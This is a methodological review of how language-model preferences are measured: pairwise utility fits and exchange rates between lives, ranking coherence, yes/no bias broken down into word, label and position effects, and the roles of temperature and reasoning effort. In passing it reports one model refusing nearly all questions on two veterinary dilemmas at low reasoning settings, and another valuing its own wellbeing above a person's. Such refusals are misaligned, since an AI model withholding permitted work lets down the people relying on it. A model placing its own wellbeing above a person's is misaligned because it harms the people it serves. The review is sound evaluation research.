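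The position effect also changes direction between pairs, which is further evidence against the idea that a model has one stock answer when it is indifferent. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour 98% of the time in the Ideal pair but 21% in the Harsh pair. The newer Claude 4 Sonnet went from 91% to 2%. A constant position effect cannot explain this reversal either, so the effect seems to depend on the quality of the options. If it also differs slightly between the two options in a pair, swapping them will not cancel it exactly, which may explain some of the small preferences at temperature 1.

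When a model's choice between two outcomes depends on which appears first, recording the pair as an even split is a reasonable approximation for ranking hundreds of varied outcomes, because the preference is weak either way. The approximation matters more when a researcher wants to know exactly how much of one thing a model would trade for another.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely quoted results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of different quantities of a good, such as the lives of people from a given country, and fitted a curve for each good X:

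U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the quantity, a_X is how quickly utility rises with the logarithm of quantity, and b_X is the utility of one unit. They dropped goods whose curves fitted poorly. Two quantities are equivalent if they have the same utility. The number of American lives that the model values as much as one Japanese life is therefore

N = exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a_US)

For GPT-4o, this came to roughly 10. The researchers also report that the model would trade about 10 Christian lives for one atheist's life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

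When the utility curve is flat, the formula turns modest differences in choice into large exchange rates, so small errors matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a_US is 0.25, which means that the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives, and that every outcome has a spread of 1. A utility difference of 0.58 between one Japanese and one American life is then enough for an exchange rate of 10, although the model would choose the Japanese life only about 66% of the time. An error of 0.1 in that difference would change the rate from 10 to about 15.

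Near ties directly affect the exchange rate, because it is the point at which two goods are equally attractive. In the car example, GPT-4o's three pairs of answers show only that it values the car between $1,000 and $10,000. If it answered "A" in both orders over most of that range, recording each pair as an even split would make the car seem equal in value to very different amounts of money. More comparisons and a fitted curve can narrow the range, but the estimate then depends on how the order of the options affects answers within it. The robustness checks don't show how much this changes the exchange rates, because they correlate whole lists of utilities and don't compare the rates.

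The published rates are also difficult to attribute to an exact model version. The paper identifies Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a dated name but lists GPT-4o only as "gpt-4o". To test whether a later model values lives differently, a researcher would need to keep the wording, labels, order, temperature, number of samples and curve-fitting rule the same. Otherwise, a difference in the rates could come from the procedure.

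### One ordering or several

Chawla and colleagues, who argue for several rankings instead of one, tried to remove the effects of wording, order and labels more thoroughly. They compared 50 items in each of four domains: jokes, the runaway-car dilemmas, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of atomic isotopes. For each pair, they used four versions of the prompt and both orders, and replaced "A" and "B" with two randomly chosen letters.

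Violations of the single-ranking rule persisted when the prompt and order were fixed, so mixing prompts and orders is unlikely to have created them. A pull towards certain answer letters is still a possible cause. In the published procedure, the researchers draw the two letters once per pair and keep them for every prompt, so each item in a pair keeps the same letter when the order is fixed. Depending on the draw, a pull towards certain letters would favour an item in one comparison and count against it in another, which could create cycles by itself. The researchers write that they concentrated on prompt and order, and did not repeat the test with fixed labels.

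Their prediction test is more convincing on this point. They hid a fifth of the item pairs at a time, fitted a statistical model to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices. A mixture of up to five rankings did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. Because the letters were random, those in the other pairs gave no information about those in a hidden pair, so learning how letters affect choices could not directly produce this improvement. However, a mixture can also fit the choice probabilities more flexibly, which may explain some of the gain.

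Describing a model's answers can take several rankings even on a question of fact, so the need for several rankings does not mean that the model has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations required the equivalent of three rankings. Two of its rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver third of the 50 cities, while the dominant one placed it 41st. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the country. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as persistent confusion about particular items, and the same could be true of some moral comparisons.

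### Making one option better

A different way to test coherence is to improve an option and see whether the model chooses it more often. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did this with outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and the same A/B prompt. For each outcome, they used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions, which formed a seven-step ladder with the original. For the town library, the ladder might go from a poorly run library to an outstanding one. The steps differed in quality or intensity, and the researchers excluded outcomes that could vary only in quantity, such as an amount of money.

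They kept 100 ladders after people and GPT-5.5 had checked them. Each model then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed outcomes, ten times in each order at temperature 0. If a model's preferences are coherent, the share of times it chooses a step over a given outcome should never fall as the step improves. The 100 ladders and 30 outcomes gave 3,000 curves for each of 16 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without reasoning.

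On average, only 59.5% of the curves kept the full order. But the models chose the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time when they compared them directly. A model could therefore prefer step 5 to step 4 directly, yet choose step 5 less often than step 4 against the same third outcome. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 kept the order in 41.3% of curves and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54.1%, which conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale.

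The test behind the 59.5% figure passes flat curves but can fail a curve for a small dip, which a single different answer out of the 20 at each step can cause. The closest curve that never reverses direction explained about 93% of the variation in the win rates on average, so many of the failures were probably small. A model that always chooses the fixed outcome passes, even though the improvement has no effect on its choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its average curves were notably flat.

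One of the 16 configurations, the GLM-4.5 base model, is also hard to compare with the others because the researchers scored it by its token probabilities, which can show much smaller dips than a count of 20 answers. Only 10.1% of its curves kept the order. Without it, the average rises to about 63%, which is still well below what a stable scale of value should produce, especially since the researchers had removed ladders with doubtful steps.

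Although the language models often failed to keep all seven steps in order, their choices were easy to predict. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 80% of the comparisons for each ladder and tested it on the rest. They measured its success with the AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trial that the ladder outcome won than to one that it lost. The average AUC was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps, so knowing the step helped to predict the choice.

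### What held-out prediction can show

The high accuracy on held-out choices in *Utility Engineering* has a similar limitation. The held-out pairs are new combinations of outcomes, but they use the same question, labels, settings and parser as the pairs used for the fit. If the format makes the model more likely to choose some outcomes, it does so in both sets, and the fitted utilities include the effect.

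Consider a program that always picks the option with the longer description. Its choices contain no cycles, and a single ranking would predict every held-out pair correctly. But the ranking would change if someone shortened the descriptions, and it would say nothing about how the program answered a question in another form. More formally, suppose that the measured utility of an outcome x in format f is

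U_f(x) = V(x) + D_f(x)

where V(x) is the part that stays the same across formats and D_f(x) is the part that depends on the format. Choices in a single format reveal only the sum. Predictions can be excellent even if V is the same for every outcome and D_f produces the whole ranking. Swapping the options removes a constant preference for the first position or the letter "A", but D_f can also include reactions to particular wordings, which stay with an outcome when it moves.

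The tests with other languages, phrasings and labels are therefore better evidence of stable preferences than the accuracy on held-out pairs, although they all still use a forced choice between two options. Mazeika and colleagues also tried open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which suggests that the utilities partly carry over to another format. The researchers also note that a model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly, even if its paired choices imply that it does.

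## Yes/no moral verdicts: word, label, position and verdict

Researchers can also measure a moral preference by describing one course of action and asking whether the model supports it. There is no second outcome to swap with the first, so they usually check the answer by asking the reverse question. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* (2025), you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The two questions are whether you leave the call to help and whether you stay on it rather than help, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

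Most of the models that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. The human participants showed no such bias. The three studies had 285, 474 and 491 participants and used dilemmas from history and earlier research, as well as everyday conflicts from the forum Reddit. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the first study covered GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

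Cheung and colleagues also found a strong omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. The two biases predict different answers. A model with only an omission bias would stay in the meeting whichever question it got, answering "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. In a fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the base version and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. The researchers therefore suspect chatbot training causes both biases.

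However, a model might answer "no" to both a question and its reverse for several reasons. It might favour the word "no", or the answer listed second, which is usually "no". It might also tend to reject whatever the question proposes, even when the answers are letters. These explanations call for different remedies, and reversing the question cannot show which is correct.

### Measuring a stance without yes or no

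Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the effects of word, label, position and verdict with about 1.35 million requests to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models ran in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings, all at temperature 1. The 20 dilemmas come from the material Cheung and colleagues used. In each, the choice with better overall consequences conflicts with a moral rule. The main results exclude two veterinary dilemmas that some models refused to answer.

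Huang first estimated each model's stance from ratings. In a typical prompt, the model rates how morally acceptable a course of action is, from 0 to 10. Huang collected ratings of both courses in each dilemma, on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The prompts used three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should"), and high numbers meant approval in some and disapproval in others, which makes 24 versions per dilemma. The stance, θ, is the average difference between the two courses after rescaling every rating to run from 0 to 1. If a model gives the course with better consequences 7 out of 10 and the alternative 4, that pair contributes +0.3. A tendency to give high numbers raises both ratings, so it cancels out in the difference.

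The ratings also depended on the wording, but only moderately. θ can range from −1 to +1, and the typical spread between versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. Across dilemmas, θ spanned at least 1.35 in every configuration, so the ratings could distinguish between dilemmas.

### Crossing the question with the order of the answers

The second step used pairs of yes/no questions that differed in one word, "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE", followed by the same course of action. Let p₊ be the share of answers that support the course when "yes" supports it, and p₋ the share that support it when "no" does. Huang combines them in two ways:

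z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first number, z, is the model's stance after averaging out its tendency to favour a particular answer. The second, b, is the contrast between the two questions, which is zero if the model treats them as opposites.

Suppose a model says "yes" to the approve question 30% of the time and "no" to the oppose question 90% of the time. Then z is +0.2, a slight preference for the course, and b is −0.6, a strong lean towards "no". Asking only the first question would show 30% support, and asking only the second would show 90%. The share of "yes" answers across both questions is (1 + b)/2, or 20% here.

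Huang then asked every question with "yes" listed first and with "no" listed first. A pull towards the word stays the same when the order changes, while a pull towards a position reverses. This gives

word = (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first) / 2

position = (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first) / 2

and the two add up to the contrast in the usual order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a contrast of −0.91, so it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. When "no" came first, the contrast was about −0.48. Balancing the order would therefore have removed less than a quarter of the bias.

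The split between word and position effects for Sonnet 4.5 is less certain than its size suggests. When "no" came first, the parser found no valid answer in 44% of replies to the oppose question and 27% of replies to the approve question. Huang used only complete sets of four prompts, which left 736 of 1,728 sets. If the missing answers differ from the rest, the split could change, although the model's strong overall lean towards "no" is hard to doubt.

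### Adding neutral labels

In these prompts, "yes" always accepts what the question proposes. The figure for "word" therefore combines a tendency to choose the word itself with a tendency to accept or reject, and Huang calls the second tendency verdict attachment. To separate the two, the third step replaced the words with labels, as in "A for yes or B for no". Each dilemma had eight prompts, covering every combination of approve or oppose, the two ways of assigning the letters, and the two printed orders.

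This design counterbalances letters and positions, so the average over all eight prompts measures verdict attachment. A positive value means the model tends to accept what the question proposes, similar to what survey researchers call acquiescence in people. The same prompts also give the label pull and the position pull, on the same scale from −1 to +1.

The table shows Huang's results for all configurations without reasoning, so it omits the two Gemini models, which ran only with reasoning. The word and position values add up to the contrast, apart from rounding.

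| Model | Contrast (yes/no) | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B) | Label pull (A/B) | Label pull (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.40 | −0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
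| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | −0.12 | −0.19 |

The bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found is still large in some Claude models, but the GPT models and Claude Sonnet 5 show little of it here. The four models with the largest contrasts show almost no attachment to either verdict when the answers are labelled A and B, so their lean towards "no" seems to come mainly from the word and its position.

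GPT-5.6 Luna shows the opposite pattern. Its contrast of −0.08 would pass an ordinary reversed-question check, but its verdict attachment is the largest in the table. Combining that attachment with Luna's average stance on the same prompts shows that, with letters as answers, Luna indicated approval in about 57% of cases when asked whether it approved and opposition in about 85% when asked whether it opposed. A consistent respondent's two figures would add up to 100%.

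Luna's verdict attachment of +0.42 comes from only 864 of the 1.35 million requests, but other labels gave similar results: +0.38 with the digits 1 and 2, +0.39 with plus and minus signs, and +0.36 with the Chinese words for yes and no. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent, with +0.26 for letters and +0.25 for digits but −0.10 for plus and minus signs. Testing only one pair of labels could not have shown this difference in consistency.

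Luna's attachment does not appear when the answers are "yes" and "no". A pull towards the word "no" might cancel it, but Luna had almost no label pull (+0.02) when the Chinese words served as labels and each stood for each verdict equally often. Alternatively, the attachment may arise mainly when a model has to translate its verdict into an assigned label, which an ordinary yes/no question does not require. In that case, +0.42 would describe Luna's answers to labelled questions, not an attachment hidden in its ordinary answers.

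### The same model with different labels

Claude Opus 5 without thinking provides the most direct evidence that the choice of label changes a result. Its label pull was −0.32 with the labels A and B and +0.01 with 1 and 2, even though the dilemmas, verbs and crossing of orders were the same.

With letters as labels, about 69% of Opus 5's answers meant yes under one assignment and 37% under the other. With digits, the figures were 50% and 48%.

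Digits do not remove the label pull for every model. Sonnet 4.5 and Luna still had pulls of −0.23 and −0.19 with them. For Sonnet 4.5, the pull grew as the labels came closer to the words "yes" and "no". It was −0.60 with "I do" and "I do not" and −0.71 with the Chinese words, although these figures cover only nine and eight dilemmas. For Opus 5, "I do" and "I do not" had almost no pull (+0.02), while plus and minus signs had about as much as letters (−0.31). Using the same labels for every model does not make the comparison fair, because labels that are neutral for one model may not be neutral for another.

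Earlier moral research had the same problem with choices between two cases. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' judgements. They concluded that previous claims about those judgements did not hold up.

### Where the bias appears

As with the labels in paired choices, these pulls matter most near ties, where a model's answers to the approve and oppose questions can diverge widely. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

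p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the stance from the ratings, and m is the size of the pull in the same units. A negative m, which represents a lean towards "no" or the second position, lowers p₊ and raises p₋. The parameter s sets how consistently the stance determines the answer. A small s makes the curve steep, so even a slight preference produces the same answer nearly every time.

Suppose m is −0.2 and s is 0.2. At an exact tie (θ = 0), p₊ is 27% and p₋ is 73%, so the contrast is −0.46. At a stance of +0.6, p₊ is 88% and p₋ is 98%, so the contrast is −0.10. For a more decisive model with the same m and an s of 0.05, the contrast is −0.96 at the tie and practically zero at +0.6. The average contrast therefore depends on how many dilemmas are close calls for a model.

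A small average is therefore better evidence against a pull when the model was close to a tie on many dilemmas. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18, so a pull could have shown up on almost all of them. Its fitted word pull was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09, which is fairly good evidence against a large pull. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small contrast, but it was close to a tie on only three dilemmas. The fit suggests that its small contrast comes from two opposing pulls, though three dilemmas are limited evidence for this.

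Huang tested the curve on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5, recording the predictions before decoding the yes/no answers. The predicted word pull was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. For position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32. Reusing the averages from the old dilemmas would have given −0.40 and −0.33, which is worse for the word but better for position. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The curve usefully explains why bias is concentrated near ties, but this test gives little reason to rely on it to predict a particular answer.

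### Why s is not temperature

The parameter s has the same place in the formula as temperature has in the softmax function, but its fitted values ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every request ran at temperature 1.

For a direct one-token answer, the difference can be written in one line. Let k be the change in stance that moves the gap between the two answers' scores by one unit. The gap is then (θ ± m)/k, and sampling at temperature T divides it again:

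p± = σ((θ ± m)/(kT)), so s = kT

At temperature 1, s equals k, which describes how the model's ratings relate to its answer scores. Raising the temperature would still increase s, so values of s, like fitted utilities, are comparable only at the same temperature.

Huang checked this with two open-weight models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3.6, whose token scores are available. The frequencies of the sampled answers matched the token probabilities at effective temperatures of 1.00 and 0.90. Their values of s were about 0.30 and 0.27, and both values roughly halved when the models reasoned first. Sampling therefore worked almost as requested, and s measured something other than the effective temperature.

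A model's s depends on which pull the fit measures, so it isn't a fixed trait. For Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, s is 0.39 in the fit for the word pull and 0.95 in the fit for the position pull. Each fit averages over the other pull, which can flatten the curve and make the model look less decisive than it is.

### Is "no" to both questions a contradiction?

Someone with no view on a dilemma could truthfully answer "no" both when asked whether they approve and when asked whether they oppose. Huang's contrast would count this neutrality as bias.

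Neutrality can explain at most a small part of the word pull of −0.70, because it should also make models reject both proposals when the answers are letters or digits. Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was +0.04 with letters, based on 11 dilemmas, and −0.13 with digits, based on all 18. GPT-5.4 mini was close to a tie on nearly as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5, but its word pull was only +0.01.

Huang also replaced the whole question in three configurations. As in the example of the call and the roommate, one question proposed the first course and the other proposed the alternative, so neutrality does not easily explain two "no" answers. The contrast still grew in size, from −0.74 to −0.94 in Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 in Sonnet 4.5. For these two models, the approve/oppose questions had given too low an estimate of the bias that Cheung and colleagues describe.

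The new questions affected Luna very differently. Its verdict attachment with A/B labels fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the new interval includes zero. It fell by similar amounts with digits and with plus and minus signs. Luna's word pull in ordinary yes/no questions went from −0.03 to −0.29. These changes are much larger than the shifts in average stance when Huang resent identical prompts days or weeks later.

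The two figures for Luna dropped by nearly the same amount, 0.29 and 0.26. This would make sense if Luna has a fairly constant bias towards the word "no" and a verdict attachment that depends on how the question is phrased. That supports the cancellation, which the Chinese labels had called into doubt. On either account, +0.42 applies to Luna with one way of reversing the question and should not be quoted as a general property of the model.

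### Eighteen dilemmas

More than a million requests make the estimate for each prompt precise, but they cover only 18 dilemmas. A different set might have produced different averages, so the intervals come from resampling the dilemmas. They are wide for some of the main results. Luna's verdict attachment is +0.42 (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58), and Opus 5's label pull is −0.32 (95% interval −0.46 to −0.20).

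Even these intervals may be too narrow. In Huang's simulations, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so about 90% of the time on average. The 18 dilemmas also draw on only 12 stories, because some stories appear in two versions, one about acting and one about failing to act. The resampling treats all 18 as separate cases.

The main conclusion does not depend on such details. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias larger than 0.05. The exceptions were the two Gemini configurations and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort. The evidence is much weaker for ranking models whose biases differ by a few hundredths, or for expecting biases of the same size on other kinds of moral questions.

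### Letting the model answer in its own words

A researcher can avoid any effect of answer words and labels by leaving them out. Huang gave the models the same dilemmas and asked them to state in their own words the one course of action they would take, without using yes, no or a letter. A second model then read each reply and recorded whether the first model had chosen one course, the other or neither.

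This moves the classification problem to the second model, where it is easier to check. Huang used two judges, one Claude model and one GPT model, and they agreed on 99.3% of the 22,741 replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had made a decision, and the judges never recorded opposite decisions in the 22,471 replies where both found one. Swapping the order of the judges' options or giving the options neutral labels did not reverse any decisions.

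Huang also read 120 replies, chosen because they were hard to classify, without seeing the judges' labels. Huang disagreed with the GPT judge only once about the direction of a decision, and never with the Claude judge. Agreement on the full classification, which includes whether the reply had decided anything, was 88% with the Claude judge and 78% with the GPT judge. These percentages do not apply to ordinary replies, but they show that the uncertainty is mostly about whether a reply reached a decision.

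The free-text decisions also matched the other measurements well. For each configuration, Huang correlated them across dilemmas with the stance from the ratings and with z, the balanced stance from the yes/no questions. The median correlation was 0.87 for both. For Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, free text correlated more closely with the ratings (0.84) than with z (0.70), as expected if a bias toward the word "no" had hidden much of the model's preference in its yes/no answers.

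Some preferences appeared in every format. Gemini 3 Flash favoured sacrificing some people in several dilemmas where the other models tended to refuse. In one dilemma, set in Rwanda, its rating-based stance was +0.99, while the average for the models was −0.67. It made the same choice in free text. With five different pairs of labels, its average stance across the dilemmas was between +0.69 and +0.85.

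Asking for free text removes the influence of answer words, labels and a printed list of answers, because the prompt contains none of them. It does not remove the effects of the story's wording or the order in which the story introduces the two courses of action, since both stayed the same throughout. An omission bias would also remain, since a model can prefer inaction in any format.

The prompt told the models to choose a single course, so a model without a preference might have picked one anyway. This weakens Huang's evidence that the models were not neutral, which is that both judges found the same decision in 97.5% of the replies. What a model says it would do may also differ from what it approves of.

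Agreement between judges shows that the replies were clear, not that the models would make the same decisions if the question were worded differently. The correlations compare the order of the dilemmas and ignore any constant shift, so a model's correlation with the ratings could stay just as high even if writing freely made it more willing to act in every dilemma. Huang's main free-text results also exclude both configurations of Haiku 4.5. Without thinking, that model had the second-largest lean towards "no" in the table.

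## Temperature and reasoning effort

Temperature cannot change which of two labels has the higher score, but it can affect whether a preference is still visible after counterbalancing. In an invented example, a model favours option X over option Y by 0.4 in score units and favours the label "A" by 1.0. X therefore scores 1.4 higher than Y when it is option A and 0.6 lower when it is option B. The table shows how often the model picks X in each case, and the pooled share when a researcher uses both orders equally often.

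| Temperature | X picked as option A | X picked as option B | Pooled share | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | undefined |
| 0.5 | 94% | 23% | 59% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 58% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 67% | 43% | 55% | 0.2 |

At temperature 0, every answer depends only on the label, so the pooled share is 50%, the same as for a model with no preference. As the temperature rises, the pooled share rises to about 59% near 0.6, then falls back towards 50% as the answers become random. A real preference therefore looks like indifference at both very low and very high temperatures.

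The last column recovers the preference. The log-odds of a share p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the logistic function. At temperature 1, the log-odds are 1.4 for the first order and −0.6 for the second. The label adds 1.0 to one figure and subtracts 1.0 from the other, so their average is 0.4, the preference assumed at the start. At other temperatures, multiplying the average by T gives 0.4.

Averaging the shares doesn't completely remove the label's effect, because the logistic curve is steeper in the middle than at the ends. Without any label pull, this model would pick X 60% of the time at temperature 1, slightly more than the pooled 58%. With the same preference but a label pull of 3.0 instead of 1.0, the pooled share would be 52%.

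### What temperature sweeps have found

Mazeika and colleagues found that temperature hardly affected the ranking of their outcomes, and a later temperature sweep on a different task suggests the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing A or B. Some prompts were neutral, while others placed the choice within a writing task, such as a news article or a Reddit post.

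Llama-3.3-70B made the same comparisons at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Its choices were tested for differences between temperatures, separately for each trait and writing task. Only 8 of the 150 tests were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce seven or eight. For the same model, changing the writing task produced 22 significant results out of 60, where chance would produce three.

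The test detects changes in which countries the model favours well, but is less sensitive to changes in how strongly it favours them. Trhlik and colleagues kept only the decisions that were the same in both orders, about 80% of trials in their main experiment. This removed many of the near ties, where temperature affects choices most. Their statistical test, Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel, also adds up signed changes across pairs of countries. If a lower temperature moved one pair from 70% to 80% and another from 30% to 20%, the two changes could cancel.

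Temperature has a different effect when the model states probabilities instead of choosing a label. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models this way. (This is not the Huang who studied yes/no moral verdicts.) In the main task, a model received a traveller's profile, a departure airport and 300 possible destinations, and wrote a probability for each destination the traveller might choose.

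Greedy decoding leaves the distribution mostly intact here because the model states it as numbers in its reply. If the model had to choose one airport, greedy decoding would put 100% on that airport. For trips from Indianapolis, the number of destinations named across repeated replies only fell from 32 at temperature 0.2 to 27 with greedy decoding. The main findings also held, including the large disagreements between models. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models gave the same top destination for only 30% of traveller profiles.

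"Robust" here means that such findings held even though the numbers changed. Varying the temperature across ten values from 0.1 to 1.0 significantly changed the highest stated probability, the entropy and the combined probability of the top five destinations in all six settings tested. The lists of top destinations also became less repeatable as temperature rose. Huang and colleagues measured the overlap between top-five lists, which is 1 for identical lists and 0.67 for two lists that share four destinations. The overlap averaged 0.93 at temperature 0.2 and 0.81 at temperature 1.0.

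### Why rankings survive when exchange rates move

If answer labels did not pull the model toward particular choices, changing the temperature would change the choice shares but not the ranking of the fitted utilities, which would all be rescaled by the same factor. Exchange rates would also stay the same, because each depends on a ratio of utility differences, in which that factor cancels.

Label pull breaks this cancellation because it hides weak preferences more than strong ones. Suppose that a model favours one library over one park by 0.4 and a hundred parks over one park by 2.0, again with a pull of 1.0 towards "A". If utility rises with the logarithm of the number of parks, as in the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, one library is worth

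N = exp(0.4 × ln(100) / 2.0) ≈ 2.5 parks

A researcher who pools the two orders first and then converts the shares into Bradley-Terry utilities would estimate that a library is worth about 2.5 parks to the model at temperature 2, 2.4 at temperature 1 and 1.8 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the estimate falls to 1, which would mean that the model values a library and a park equally. At every temperature above 0, the hundred parks rank first, the library second and the single park last, so a rank correlation between temperatures would be perfect even as the exchange rate fell toward 1.

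Averaging the log-odds of the two orders before fitting the utilities gives 2.5 at every temperature above 0. This works only if the label adds the same amount to the score in both orders and the researcher has enough answers to estimate each share. The data must also keep the two orders separate, which is a good reason to publish them that way.

It is still unknown how much temperature changes real exchange rates. Trhlik and colleagues varied temperature for the country comparisons, which produce rankings, but not for the utilities from which they calculated exchange rates.

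### Using temperature to recover a preference

Yin and colleagues use the loss of information at temperature 0 to distinguish weak preferences from indifference. In their hypothetical example, option a has a value of 5 and option b a value of 5.1, but whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2, so at temperature 0 the model always chooses the first option.

If a higher temperature adds random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the value of the first option, option a wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the choices, because the noise occasionally outweighs the bonus, and more often in favour of b, the better option.

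The same masking occurs with more than two options. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle of three "Plain" colours. Rotating the colours through every position would produce a three-way tie, even if the model preferred one of them.

Temperature 0 can also make a preference between groups hard to interpret. When Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between a man and a woman for a job, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time. But the candidate in the favoured position won 92.8% of these comparisons, almost as often as when both candidates had the same gender (93.6%). The 54.8% therefore mostly reflects cases where a preference for women was strong enough to overcome the position effect, and weaker preferences would barely affect it.

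Yin and colleagues also suggest using the shares at temperature 1 to compare the strength of preferences, counting an 80% preference as stronger than a 60% one. This comparison is reliable only if the position effect is about equally strong in both pairs. In the opening example, the same preference of 0.4 produced pooled shares from 52% to 60%, depending on the label pull, and in their experiments the position effect varied greatly between pairs. Averaging the log-odds would make the comparison fairer.

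They conclude that higher temperatures can make preference measurements more precise, contrary to the usual advice. That is true compared with temperature 0, but precision falls again if the temperature is too high. With 100 answers in each order, the standard error of the recovered preference in the opening example is about 0.12 at temperature 0.5, 0.16 at temperature 1 and 0.29 at temperature 2. Below about 0.3, the model may pick X in all 100 answers when X is option A, which makes the log-odds infinite. A moderate temperature works best, but the ideal value depends on the strength of the pull, which a researcher doesn't know beforehand.

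Sampling at a higher temperature gives no information beyond what is in the token probabilities. If a provider returns these probabilities, one request with the options in each order gives the log-odds directly, apart from any variation between identical requests.

### When the model reasons before it answers

These calculations assume that the model writes the label first. If it writes its reasoning first, the preferred option can change with the temperature.

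Suppose a model deciding between the library and the park starts its reasoning in one of three ways. At temperature 1, it starts with the cost 40% of the time, and then always chooses the park. It starts with children's education 30% of the time and with quiet places to study the other 30%, and then always chooses the library. The library therefore wins 60% of the time at temperature 1. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely start, which is the cost, so the park wins every time. In this example, the majority choice switches from the park to the library as the temperature rises past about 0.4.

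The greedy answer reflects the most likely line of reasoning, while repeated sampling averages over all lines of reasoning. When a model usually reasons before answering, preferences measured at temperature 0 and temperature 1 can therefore measure different things. This effect is separate from the label pull in the opening example, and swapping the labels would not remove it. The results from Llama-3.3-70B suggest that reversals between the two temperatures are rare in comparisons of countries, at least among decisions that agree in both orders.

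### Reasoning requested and reasoning produced

Many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, usually with levels such as "low" and "high", and some accept a budget in tokens. These settings don't reliably show how much a model reasoned. Huang counted the reasoning tokens in the yes/no experiments and found that the models often produced none.

At low effort, 96.5% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, 99.1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 5 and 60.5% of requests to GPT-5.6 Luna used no reasoning tokens. Sonnet 4.6 still reasoned very little with a budget of 8,000 tokens, using a median of seven. It reasoned at length only at maximum effort, with a median of 656 tokens.

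Comparing Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off and at low effort barely tests the effect of reasoning, so finding no difference would not show that reasoning has no effect on the model's preferences. Published results should include the number of reasoning tokens as well as the setting.

Comparing replies that contain reasoning with replies that don't can mislead, because a model that decides for itself when to reason may do so more often on difficult dilemmas. The two groups would then differ in their questions as well as in whether they contain reasoning. It is safer to compare the settings the researcher assigned and to report how much reasoning each one produced.

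The reasoning setting may also change a model's behaviour even when the model reasons very little. With thinking off or at low effort, Sonnet 4.6 refused between 471 and 479 of the 480 rating questions about two veterinary dilemmas. With the 8,000-token budget, it refused none. Huang collected the answers in the same period. The median of seven tokens covers all requests with that budget, so the veterinary questions may have prompted more reasoning than most. If they did not, something else about the request must have made the difference.

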